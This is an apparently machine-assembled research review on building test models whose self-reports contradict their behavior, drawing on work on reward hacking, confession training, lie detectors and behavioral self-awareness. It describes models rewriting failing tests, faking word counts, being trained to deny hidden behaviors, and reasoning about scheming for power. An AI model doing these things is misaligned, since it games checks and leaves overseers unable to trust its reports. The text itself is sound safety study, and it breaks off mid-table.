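# Building test models whose beliefs about themselves do not match their behavior

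## Why methods that question a model need test models that are wrong about themselves

In AI safety research, a model organism is an AI model that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. Most model organisms built so far misbehave and then deny it when asked. A rarer kind misbehaves but sincerely describes itself as behaving well. Researchers need this kind because several safety methods question a model about its motives and conduct, and even an honest model cannot report flaws it is unaware of.

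### How developers train models and plant flaws in them

Developers first train a large language model to predict text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to shape its behavior. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. This changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that similar answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

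The grader is often another model or an automatic test, and it makes mistakes. Reward hacking means exploiting those mistakes to get a high score instead of doing the task. In one experiment from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even where the true count was different, and a grader that was bad at counting let this pass. In its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. So the model had the relevant fact about its own answer, and anyone who read the reasoning could see this.

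Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers who want to plant a flaw often leave the original model fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Researchers can train several adapters separately and combine them, which makes it easy to install a behavior in one step and a habit of denying it in another.

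In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the general case for building models with known flaws. Nobody had strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, above all models that deceive their trainers, and a model good at deception would escape detection anyway. They proposed starting with models that researchers had deliberately given the flaw. They also set out a scale of realism. The least realistic method is to train the bad behavior in directly, which shows only that a model can have it. In the most realistic cases, the behavior appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it, which is evidence about how likely it is in practice.

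### What questioning assumes

The simplest way to question a model is to ask it about its own behavior, motives or training. Its answers are called self-reports. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) describe questionnaire-style prompts about values and hypothetical conduct as the standard method of assessing safety, but they doubt that it suits systems acting in the real world. Two other methods are meant to make the answers more trustworthy. Confession training rewards a model for a separate, honest account of what it did wrong. Lie detectors use a model's text or internal activity to estimate whether it believes what it is asserting.

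All of these assume that the model has the knowledge and that the problem is getting it out. For lie detectors, the standard definition of lying makes this assumption explicit. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement made while believing it to be false. Confession training relies on the same assumption. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect it to work because a model that misbehaved on purpose can easily produce the evidence, and they find that honest confession fails more often when the model was confused. Even *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which is favorable to plain interviews, names strategic misreporting as the danger and does not discuss a model that would answer truthfully if it had the knowledge.

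Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the gap in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They used examples in the prompt to teach models that a star marks the correct option in a multiple-choice question, then put the star on a wrong option. Models picked that option and justified the choice from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. This looks like lying, but the process that wrote the justification may have had no information that the star mattered. In that case, the model was making up a plausible reason for a choice it could not inspect, and training it to answer "did you lie?" would not help. Hopkins and colleagues offer this as one of three explanations and did not test it on the model's internals.

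The best-known evidence that models know something about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The paper fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its reply or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. This suggests some privileged access, because if self-prediction were just learning from data, the second model should do as well as the first, and a stronger one should do better. But the access was limited. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%, and the models failed to predict properties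 of longer outputs such as stories.

Models' self-reports are also unreliable for ordinary traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior by people and by a judge model. The raters agreed well about which models were guarded (a correlation of 0.63), but the models' own ratings of their guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ones. Self-rated verbosity did not predict how many words a model wrote. The correlation was 0.12, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.47, which is wide enough with 25 models that a modest real relationship is possible. Deliberate misreporting is a poor explanation for results like these, because a model has little apparent reason to lie about its word count. The results are a reason not to assume that a model knows its own dispositions,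 and the dispositions that matter for safety are harder to observe than length.

### The case for the unknowing misaligned model

Alexa Pan (2025) argues in *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* that this could happen with the most serious flaws, though Pan labels the post exploratory and speculative. Pan counts an AI as misaligned if it acts in a reasonably coherent, goal-directed way across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. The AI is *unknowingly* misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers about its future egregious behavior and the goals behind it. Pan defines knowing in terms of prediction, so the argument doesn't depend on a view about machine consciousness.

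The comparison with overseers makes the category broad. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that it would try to seize power if it could, while its overseers, who have watched it try in staged tests, say 90%. The model falls in the category even though it is far from believing it is harmless. Two narrower terms are useful for building test models. Self-ignorance is having a behavior without an accurate belief about having it. False self-belief is the stronger case, in which the model believes it does not have the behavior.

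In Pan's account, a model could be wrong about itself simply because a deployed AI meets a huge range of situations. It cannot foresee them all, and it may not be able to tell how it would act in one without being in it. If developers had filtered stories of AI takeover out of the training data, for example, the model might behave modestly until a blatant opportunity forced it to consider taking over, and only then decide in favor of it. Long reflection on its values could change its conduct, and so could learning how people have treated AIs. A model with a secret loyalty that a password switches on might be unaware of the loyalty until it sees the password.

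Pan argues that such a model can be dangerous even before it discovers its long-term goal. Scheming, in the sense of behaving well in training so as to gain power later, seems to require knowing the goal. But a model that thinks it might have a long-term goal can reason that behaving well in training will help if the goal is real and sacrifice little if it is not. Nor does the model need to know its goal precisely, since power helps with most goals. Pressure to reason briefly, and monitoring of the reasoning, might even discourage it from investigating what its goal is. Models can also do damage without scheming, by following habits such as reward hacking.

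Cooney and colleagues, however, suggest that the most dangerous misalignment may need a model that is aware of its goal in many contexts, because it would otherwise be hard to keep a strategy coherent across many separate conversations. The wager explains why an uncertain model might seek power in general, but it does less to explain how copies of that model would coordinate on a specific plan. Models that know their goals are therefore probably the more likely source of the worst outcomes, though models that don't could still do plenty of harm.

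A model might also discover its misalignment the first time it acts on it, by reasoning that an aligned AI would not do the same. Pan grants that this is plausible but gives two reasons it might fail. Separate runs of the same weights may share no memory of what the others did, and an instance that notices itself reward hacking has only weak evidence that it would ever attempt a takeover.

A system can be good at hacking or persuasion but bad at examining itself. This is the reply to the next objection, that an AI too poor at introspection to know its own goals will be too weak to be dangerous. Pan does concede that if the AI has had no chance to investigate its own goals, that is some evidence that the developers' controls are working.

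The last objection is that a model unaware that it will misbehave should be easier to catch, because it has no reason to be sneaky. Pan partly agrees in the case of reward hackers, but replies that overseers lose every tool that relies on the model's self-knowledge. The model can say it does not expect to behave egregiously, and a lie detector will be right not to flag the statement, because the model is not lying and has nothing to confess. Its chain of thought may never mention what it will later do, because the possibility has not come up.

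### How likely it is

Pan also puts a number on the possibility. Given that misaligned AIs exist in the near future, the chance that humans understand their goals better than they do is the product of three guesses:

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

The 25% is for low introspection, meaning that the AI cannot read its values off its own internal states. Pan thinks this is unlikely but possible, partly because successful introspection so far has often involved special training that developers might choose not to give. The 30% is for low reflection, meaning that the AI cannot work out its values from its past behavior or by reasoning about what it would do. Inoculation prompting could raise this figure. In this training technique, developers tell the model that some narrow misbehavior is allowed and does not mean that it is misaligned, which makes its past behavior weaker evidence about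 its values. The 60% is for what Pan calls differential goals research, meaning that humans can discover the AI's values by running experiments on it, but the AI cannot do so by running experiments on itself.

Pan calls these "very quick guesses", and their product is at least as rough. Multiplying them is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Low introspection and low reflection probably go together, since a weak model would be bad at both. If a model that cannot introspect had a 60% chance of failing at reflection too, the total would double to 9%. Pan expects a higher figure for weaker models and for cases where developers deliberately keep a model uninformed.

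The last factor is also too strict for testing a questioning method, because it requires that humans find out the truth by other means. An interview fails on a model that does not know its goals, whether or not its overseers know them, and overseers with no other source of information are the ones most likely to rely on the interview. Without that requirement, Pan's own figures give an estimate between 4.5% and 7.5%. The estimate was never meant to cover lesser flaws, such as a habit of reward hacking that falls short of a coherent goal.

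### What the existing test models leave out

The usual model organisms are trained to hide a behavior they seem to know they have. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. To install the behavior, they trained an adapter on either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it. The resulting models often admitted the behavior when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were aware of the behavior, but also as a defect, because a capable misaligned model would keep quiet. So they froze the first adapter, trained a second one to resist confessing, and added the two together.

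The model was meant to know about the behavior and deny it, but it is less clear whether the knowledge survives the second round of training. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some may have only a trained habit of denial, with no belief either way.

Cooney and colleagues responded by training 13 model organisms that show their knowledge in the chain of thought. One believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine endings. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then answers that it has no information. This is the right design for testing a lie detector, because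 a denial is only a lie if the model believes otherwise. It also excludes every model that denies a behavior because it is unaware of it. Cooney and colleagues think that someone could probably train a model that has misaligned goals but is not aware enough of them to report them honestly.

A method tested only on models that know their flaw has therefore not been tested on models that are wrong about themselves, however well it scored. It might still do better on them than the argument so far suggests, because a confession comes after the answer, and a model that rereads its transcript could notice a fault it was unaware of while writing. Testing this requires a model whose flaw its builders can demonstrate and whose denials are sincere.

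## What it takes for a model to be wrong about itself, and how to measure it

A test model that is wrong about itself must misbehave at a stable, measurable rate, deny the behavior when asked, and have no accurate self-belief that contradicts the denial. A self-belief is whatever the model takes to be true of itself, as shown by its answers, reasoning and choices together. Builders can check the first two requirements by running the model and asking it about its behavior. The third is harder to check because a model that is lying can give the same denial as one that is mistaken.

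### Four states that can produce the same denial

Suppose a coding assistant's builders have seen that when it fails to fix a bug, it rewrites the failing test so that it passes in 40% of cases. They now ask the assistant whether it changes tests to make them pass.

An assistant with an accurate self-belief expects to rewrite tests fairly often. If it is honest, it says so and might advise the user to look over the test files. A model that conceals this behavior has the same expectation but answers no.

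A model with no belief on the matter may also answer no, but its answer isn't based on anything about its own conduct. It may be repeating what AI assistants usually say about themselves, or it may have a conditioned response, a trained habit of giving this reply to this question. A model with a false self-belief believes that it leaves tests alone, and this belief affects other things it does. If asked to plan a review of its own work, for example, it might leave out the test files because it expects to find nothing wrong there.

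A model is ignorant of itself whether it has no belief about its behavior or a false one, so both cases meet the specification. The false belief is probably the harder test, because a model that holds it might explain away evidence that a model with no belief would learn from.

The same ambiguity led Cooney and colleagues to doubt that many existing model organisms are really lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a conditioned response to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The whining misleads the owner, but the dog may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. The paper also shows that some prompts meant to make a model lie appear to change what it believes instead. If the model believes its false statement, the example can't be used to test a lie detector, but creating a false belief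 is the goal when building a self-ignorant model.

A belief should therefore affect more than the model's answers to direct questions. Telling ignorance from concealment requires tests for these other effects, but the first step is to measure how far the model's description of itself is from its behavior.

### The correlation and the gap

To measure how wrong a model is about itself, researchers choose a set of conditions (situations in which the behavior could occur) and run the model many times in each. For condition i, the behavior rate yᵢ is the share of runs in which the model misbehaved, and the self-predicted rate sᵢ is the share the model predicts when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares these rates using two measures.

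The correlation between s and y, which runs from −1 to +1, measures whether the model can tell where it misbehaves more and where less. The mean signed gap measures whether its forecasts are too low or too high overall. Over C conditions it is

gap = (1/C) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ),

so a negative gap means that the model understates the behavior.

Suppose the coding assistant rewrites tests in 20% of Python cases, 40% of Java cases and 60% of C++ cases. If it forecasts 0%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is +1 but the gap is −20 points, because the forecasts rank the languages correctly and are each 20 points too low. If it forecasts 60%, 40% and 20%, the gap is zero but the correlation is −1, because the order is reversed. If it forecasts 0% for every language, the gap is −40 points and the correlation is undefined, since the forecasts do not vary. Blandfort and Pawar score the correlation as zero in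 this case. A successful test model will often make such uniform forecasts, and the gap is then the more informative number.

Asking a model about itself can also change how it behaves. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviors, followed by tasks that tested those behaviors. On a task about giving in to social pressure, what the models said they intended correlated at +0.47 with what they did when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. The questionnaire answers were fairly consistent between the two set-ups (a correlation of +0.59), but the behavior was not (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire had changed the behavior it was meant to predict, so builders should measure s and y in separate conversations.

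Some of the agreement survived. On a task about honest expression of confidence, the correlation fell only from +0.67 to +0.53, and two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept clearly positive correlations overall. So self-reports are sometimes informative. But these correlations compare runs of one model under different sampling settings and prompt wordings, so they do not show that the model knows how its behavior varies from one situation to another.

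### Why a gap alone shows little

A model can forecast its own behavior without using any information about itself. Its training data includes a lot of text about AI assistants, so it can describe a typical assistant in the first person. If that description is wrong, the gap between forecast and behavior will be large, but the error is about AI assistants in general. The description can also happen to be right, and the forecast will then look like self-knowledge that the model doesn't have.

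Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to separate these possibilities. They used nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by AI agents, with exam accuracy as a comparison. Their twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these last three entered once with reasoning and once without. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the behavior rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer after the user insists on a different one.

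Measured rates are noisy, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of +1. For example, a true rate of 40%, measured on 20 questions, has a standard error of about 11 points. For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. They dropped cases where the ceiling fell below about 0.71, because a low score there could come from noise alone.

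They then varied how much the model saw and who the question was about. The table gives the average correlation with the model's measured behavior.

| What the model sees | Forecast about itself | Forecast about capable AI agents in general | Other models' average forecast about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

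When models had only a description, their forecasts about themselves were almost worthless. Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the models about AI agents in general worked just as well as asking about themselves. The difference was −0.03 (interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage of asking models about themselves is small. Their forecasts also fit other models' behavior (+0.25) nearly as well as their own (+0.27). Even when a model saw its own past rates, a separate analyst model given the same record forecast its behavior better (+0.28 against +0.19).

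These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing specific to itself to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's behavior was specific to that model, using the formula 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with the average behavior of the other models and c is the noise ceiling. The share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% for policy violations by agents, but forecasts of those violations reached only +0.11 even with the test items. This is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge than a low score on exam accuracy would be, but it may partly reflect missing information, because the model saw only the opening situation of these long tasks and had to guess the rest.

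After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behavior could predict, the forecasts made from exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behavior, and the interval excluded zero. This could reflect a little self-knowledge or a good reading of the test items. Larger models were not detectably better. Their plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement with scale.

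The models reliably forecast less misbehavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the difference was 15 points, or 9 points when they saw the exact items. They also forecast higher exam accuracy for themselves. The differences consistently favored the models, but Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

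### Splitting the gap

The question about AI in general gives a way to divide up a gap. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of cases. It predicts 5% for itself and 20% for AI in general. Writing g for the general forecast,

s − y = (g − y) + (s − g)

5 − 40 = (20 − 40) + (5 − 20)

−35 = −20 − 15.

Of the 35 points, 20 are generic error, which remains when the question is no longer about the model. The other 15 appear only when the question is about the model.

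A model can have generic error without being mistaken about AI. If typical models do misbehave in 20% of cases, the general forecast is correct, and the 20 points measure how unusual this model is. A test model is unusual by design, so we should expect a large generic error from one that has learned nothing about its own training.

The same split can be applied to Blandfort and Pawar's averages. In an evaluation of misuse under escalating pressure, the models understated their own misbehavior by 42 points, but they also understated that of AI agents in general by 35, so most of the gap was generic. In scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction, the gap was 33 points, about half of it generic. The total alone can be misleading. For reward hacking, it was only −2 points, because a general forecast that was 31 points too high almost cancelled a 32-point shift in the models' own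 favor. The models' forecasts were close on average but had almost no correlation (+0.02) with where they reward hacked.

The part that concerns the self could still come from a false self-belief, from concealment, or from the model answering a slightly different question. In a check on wording, Blandfort and Pawar found that 72% of answers about what the model itself would do were exactly zero, against 49% when they asked about a typical assistant in the same situation. A model that answers zero may be stating a policy ("I would not") rather than estimating its behavior. The denials also depended on how incriminating the question sounded. When they spelled out in the question that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%. That looks more like self-presentation than ignorance, but they acknowledge that an invented answer,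 a sincere self-image borrowed from text about other AIs, and a consistent lie can all produce the same transcript.

### Evidence from comparing models with each other

Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure whether a model's self-reports match where it behaves worse. Another approach is to compare models and test whether those that describe themselves as more cautious or more talkative than others really are. Describing AI assistants in general would not help a model on this test, because the description would be the same for every model.

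Earlier work of this kind, such as *The Personality Illusion* (2025), found that models' stable descriptions of their own traits did not consistently predict their behavior. But it used questionnaires written for people, so the mismatch may have come from measuring the wrong traits. Juan Manuel Contreras ruled out that explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five stable traits, and 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary prompts on the same traits.

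On average, self-description correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings explains some of this, but it would still have allowed correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Perceived verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models, so the study has too few to establish whether the exception is real. The ratings also rest on only 20 prompts, and models from the same developer are not independent.

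The questionnaire contained statements to agree or disagree with and scenarios with a choice of replies. Both covered the same tendencies, but when Contreras ranked the models by their answers to each, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). If the models had settled beliefs about themselves, the rankings should have agreed at least somewhat, so the result fits models with no self-belief better than models with a false one. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the mismatch also appears within single models, where stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less of the corresponding behavior.

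Contreras's results also suggest that the measured value of y can depend on whether a model or a person rates the behavior. For responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A builder who uses a model to judge behavior could therefore find that it matches the self-report when human raters would not. Builders can avoid this problem by counting a concrete act, such as an edit to a test file.

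### Training can change both the behavior and the self-report

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can learn to describe itself accurately from a record of its own behavior. They fine-tuned four models on their measured answers to a large set of yes-or-no questions. The models became much better at predicting the tendency covered in training, but the gains did not spread broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed that tendency, by about 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B and 5 points in Gemma 4 31B, so a tuned model could partly be describing how it behaved before training.

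They also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used, in which a model learns to predict features of its reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. A model can therefore get better at predicting its next answer without learning how it tends to behave. The evidence is mixed even on whether a model can predict its own single answers better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how one of them would respond to altered prompts, and the other model did as well as the one predicting itself.

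Training a model to say that it leaves tests alone may also make it rewrite fewer tests, so anyone who plants a false self-description has to measure the model's behavior again afterwards.

A model can also gain self-knowledge that its training didn't target. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters learned to make choices according to set preferences. At an early checkpoint (a saved stage of training), it scored 0.82 on the choices but only about 0.25 on how faithfully it reported the preferences behind them. At a later checkpoint, it scored 0.92 on the choices and 0.83 on the reports, although the training never covered self-reports. A builder who confirms that a model doesn't know its own preferences at one checkpoint can't assume that this is still true at the next.

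### The comparison with the base model

Ordinary models, then, already lack some knowledge of their own behavior. They describe themselves in generic and overly flattering terms, and they often deny harmful behavior outright. If a builder trains in a bad behavior and the model denies it, the model may have given the same answer before the training. To show that the training made a difference, the builder needs the same measurements from the model before the flaw was added.

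Suppose the coding assistant started from a base model that rewrote tests in 10% of cases and predicted 5% for itself and 20% for AI in general. After training, it rewrites tests in 40% of cases, and both forecasts are unchanged. The gap between its forecast for itself and its actual rate has grown from −5 to −35 points. The part of the gap specific to the self, which is the model's forecast for itself minus its forecast for AI in general, is still −15 points. The gap grew only because the model's behavior changed while its forecasts stayed the same.

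This model is more self-ignorant than its base model, and it is useful for testing whether an interview misses a serious flaw. But it describes itself exactly as it did before training, so it is not evidence that the builder planted a false self-belief. The forecasts could not provide much evidence of one either, because a model that already predicts 5% for itself can go only 5 points lower, and many base models start at zero. To show a false self-belief, the builder has to find it in the model's reasoning and choices, and show that the base model lacks it. In the code-review example, the base model would list the test files as something to check, and the trained model would not.

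## Training a behavior without ever describing it

The simplest way to try to build a self-ignorant model is to train the bad behavior through examples alone. To make a coding assistant that rewrites failing tests, a builder would collect transcripts in which an assistant does this, delete every remark about the rewriting, and fine-tune a model on the rest. The model never reads that it tampers with tests, and nobody trains it to deny doing so. If models learned about themselves only from text about themselves, this one would still describe itself as it did before fine-tuning and would sincerely deny tampering with tests.

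Models can often describe behavior they learned this way. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) named this ability behavioral self-awareness in *Tell Me About Yourself*. A model has this ability if it can accurately describe a behavior that its training examples demonstrated but never described, without examples of that behavior in the prompt.

### Risk-seeking models that call themselves bold

Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to write several hundred questions that offer two options, such as a sure $50 or a 50% probability of $100. (The paper gives the number as 500 in one place and 288 in another.) The answer in each training example was a single letter, always the one for the riskier option. They removed words such as "risk", "safe" and "chance", so the data contained no description of the pattern. They then flipped every answer to make a second dataset for training a cautious model. They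 fine-tuned GPT-4o five times on each dataset and repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B.

After training, the researchers asked the models seven questions, using ten wordings of each for GPT-4o. Three questions, such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, required an answer of a word or two, and three required a rating from 0 to 100. For the seventh, which was indirect, they gave the model a rule that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked it an unrelated question, such as why cats purr.

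When asked to describe their attitude to risk in one word, the risk-seeking GPT-4o models answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The cautious models always answered "cautious". The word "risk" in that question is a hint, so the models were also asked, without mentioning risk, what attitude they had been trained to have when choosing between two options. The risk-seeking models answered "bold" 52% of the time, against 3% for the original GPT-4o. The risk-seeking models gave more risk-seeking answers than the cautious ones on all seven questions for GPT-4o, and on six for Llama.

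The language question best distinguishes a self-belief from a conditioned response, because the model had to use a fact about itself to answer a question about something else. A trained habit of answering "bold" to questions about risk would not make a model explain in German why cats purr.

The behavior and the self-report both appeared after very little training. After one pass through 32 examples, the probability that GPT-4o chose the riskier of two lotteries rose from 56% to 98%, and its self-rated appetite for risk rose from 3 to 57 out of 100. But the rating was much less stable than the behavior. After one pass through 128 examples, the model still chose the riskier lottery 95% of the time but rated itself at only 21. Betley and colleagues suggest in another context that training models to call themselves safe assistants may make them less likely to describe themselves as risky, which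 would be consistent with the low rating.

The cautious models' ratings are weaker evidence. These models accurately rated themselves at about 2 to 6, but the original GPT-4o had already rated itself at 3, which was inaccurate because it chose the riskier lottery more than half the time. Training changed the behavior so that a low rating became accurate.

Betley and colleagues also varied the learning rate, so models trained on the same data differed in how much risk they took. Within each dataset, models that took more risks tended to report taking more. The correlations were 0.45 and 0.67, with wide intervals (0.03 to 0.74 and 0.34 to 0.86). The models may therefore have been reporting something about their own behavior, beyond what their training examples had in common.

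### A stranger goal, and insecure code

Risk-seeking people are common in ordinary text, and they tend to say that they like risk. One commenter on a post by Betley, Bao and colleagues summarizing an updated version of the paper suggested that fine-tuning had moved the model toward this kind of character, and that the self-description came with it. The commenter expected a model to be much less aware of its own behavior when no familiar character behaves that way.

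One of the researchers replied by citing their experiments with Make Me Say, a game in which one player secretly tries to get the other to say a particular word. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 1,000 winning dialogues for each word. The word never appeared in the data, and they kept only games in which the other player failed to guess it afterwards, so no single dialogue revealed the goal. The models scored above 0.9 at naming their word. They scored lower on questions about the goal itself, but still above the baselines. The commenter was not persuaded, because they saw nothing unusual about a character who wants someone to say something.

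A preference for getting as many apples as possible is probably rarer in ordinary text than an appetite for risk. The models reported it more weakly, even though Betley and colleagues trained it for ten passes instead of three. This fits the commenter's prediction, but it is only one case.

The insecure-code result is the most discouraging one for someone building a misaligned test model. In the updated version, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, without ever describing that code as insecure. The model then described its own code as insecure. This is close to the case of the assistant that rewrites tests, since the behavior is harmful and the model would usually deny it when describing itself. On some questions, however, the model's self-reports were noisy and only slightly better than the baselines.

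### How examples can teach a fact that none of them contains

Betley and colleagues explain these results as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from many training examples taken together, with none of them in its prompt and without writing out any steps. In the risk experiment, the hidden fact is the model's own policy, but it doesn't have to be about the model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies a task in which a model learns distances and directions between an unnamed city and other places, and can then name the city and answer questions about it.

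"Reasoning" may overstate what happens. Training has to make the riskier answer more likely across hundreds of different questions. The original model already has an internal representation of risk, so training doesn't have to store a separate correction for each question. Pushing the model's activity in the direction that represents risk makes all the risky answers more likely at once, and it also makes words like "bold" more likely when the model describes itself.

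Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter on a single layer and examined what it added to the model's internal activity on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In both cases, the additions lay almost exactly along one line. For a model trained to be cautious, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in several languages, as well as "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution.

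A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activity. Wang and colleagues trained one directly instead of using the adapter, and it did at least as well on the self-report test for risk.

### One vector for the behavior and the description

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to insecure code and Make Me Say, using the smallest possible adapter. For a layer with weights W and input x, a LoRA adapter of rank r changes the output to

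h = Wx + (α/r) B A x,

where A has r rows, B has r columns and α sets the strength. With r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so

h = Wx + α (a·x) b.

Since a·x is a number, the adapter can only move the output along one fixed direction, b, by an amount that depends on the input. A steering vector is even simpler, because it adds the same vector for every input.

The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior. Bozoukov and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B for risk, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for insecure code and Gemma 2 27B for the game.

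| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One steering vector, trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The steering vector was trained only to make the insecure code in the training set more likely, but it also produced the admission that the code was insecure. If the behavior and its description share a cause, weakening the vector to suppress the admission will probably weaken the behavior too.

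The evidence for a shared cause is incomplete. The scores cover only what the models said about themselves, not how insecure the steered model's code was. There are also no scores from before training, when the models might have given some of the same answers. Even if one vector can produce both effects, another way of training the behavior could still produce one without the other.

Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a general self-awareness direction but did not find one. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and applying one in the other's domain produced correct self-reports only 10% to 22% of the time. There is probably no single faculty of self-knowledge that a builder could switch off, so the builder would have to separate each behavior from the model's description of it.

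### Models that became harmful and were then retrained

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly across many unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The examples show only the narrow behavior, so the gap between what they show and what the model has to report is wider here. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect the broader change and its later reversal.

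They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then fine-tuned each resulting model again on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, they had 15 models. To measure harmfulness, they generated ten answers from each model to each of 320 provocative prompts, had a judge model score the answers, and kept only the worst of each ten. They also asked the models what they would do in hypothetical dilemmas and had them rate themselves in four formats, including a version of the German-or-French question.

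Across the 15 models, harmfulness had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of 0.79 with self-assessment and 0.90 with stated intentions. The correlation between stated intentions and self-assessment was 0.89. The correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment is the most relevant, because the other two involve the models' answers about hypothetical choices.

Part of that 0.79 comes from the easy contrast between untouched models and misaligned ones. Within each group, the published averages give a correlation between harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness of about 0.78 for the six misaligned models but only 0.41 for the six retrained ones. Both numbers are imprecise because each comes from only six models. The results for the trivia models show where the self-reports went wrong. All scores run from 0 to 1.

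| Model | Measure | Original | After wrong trivia | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Harmfulness | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
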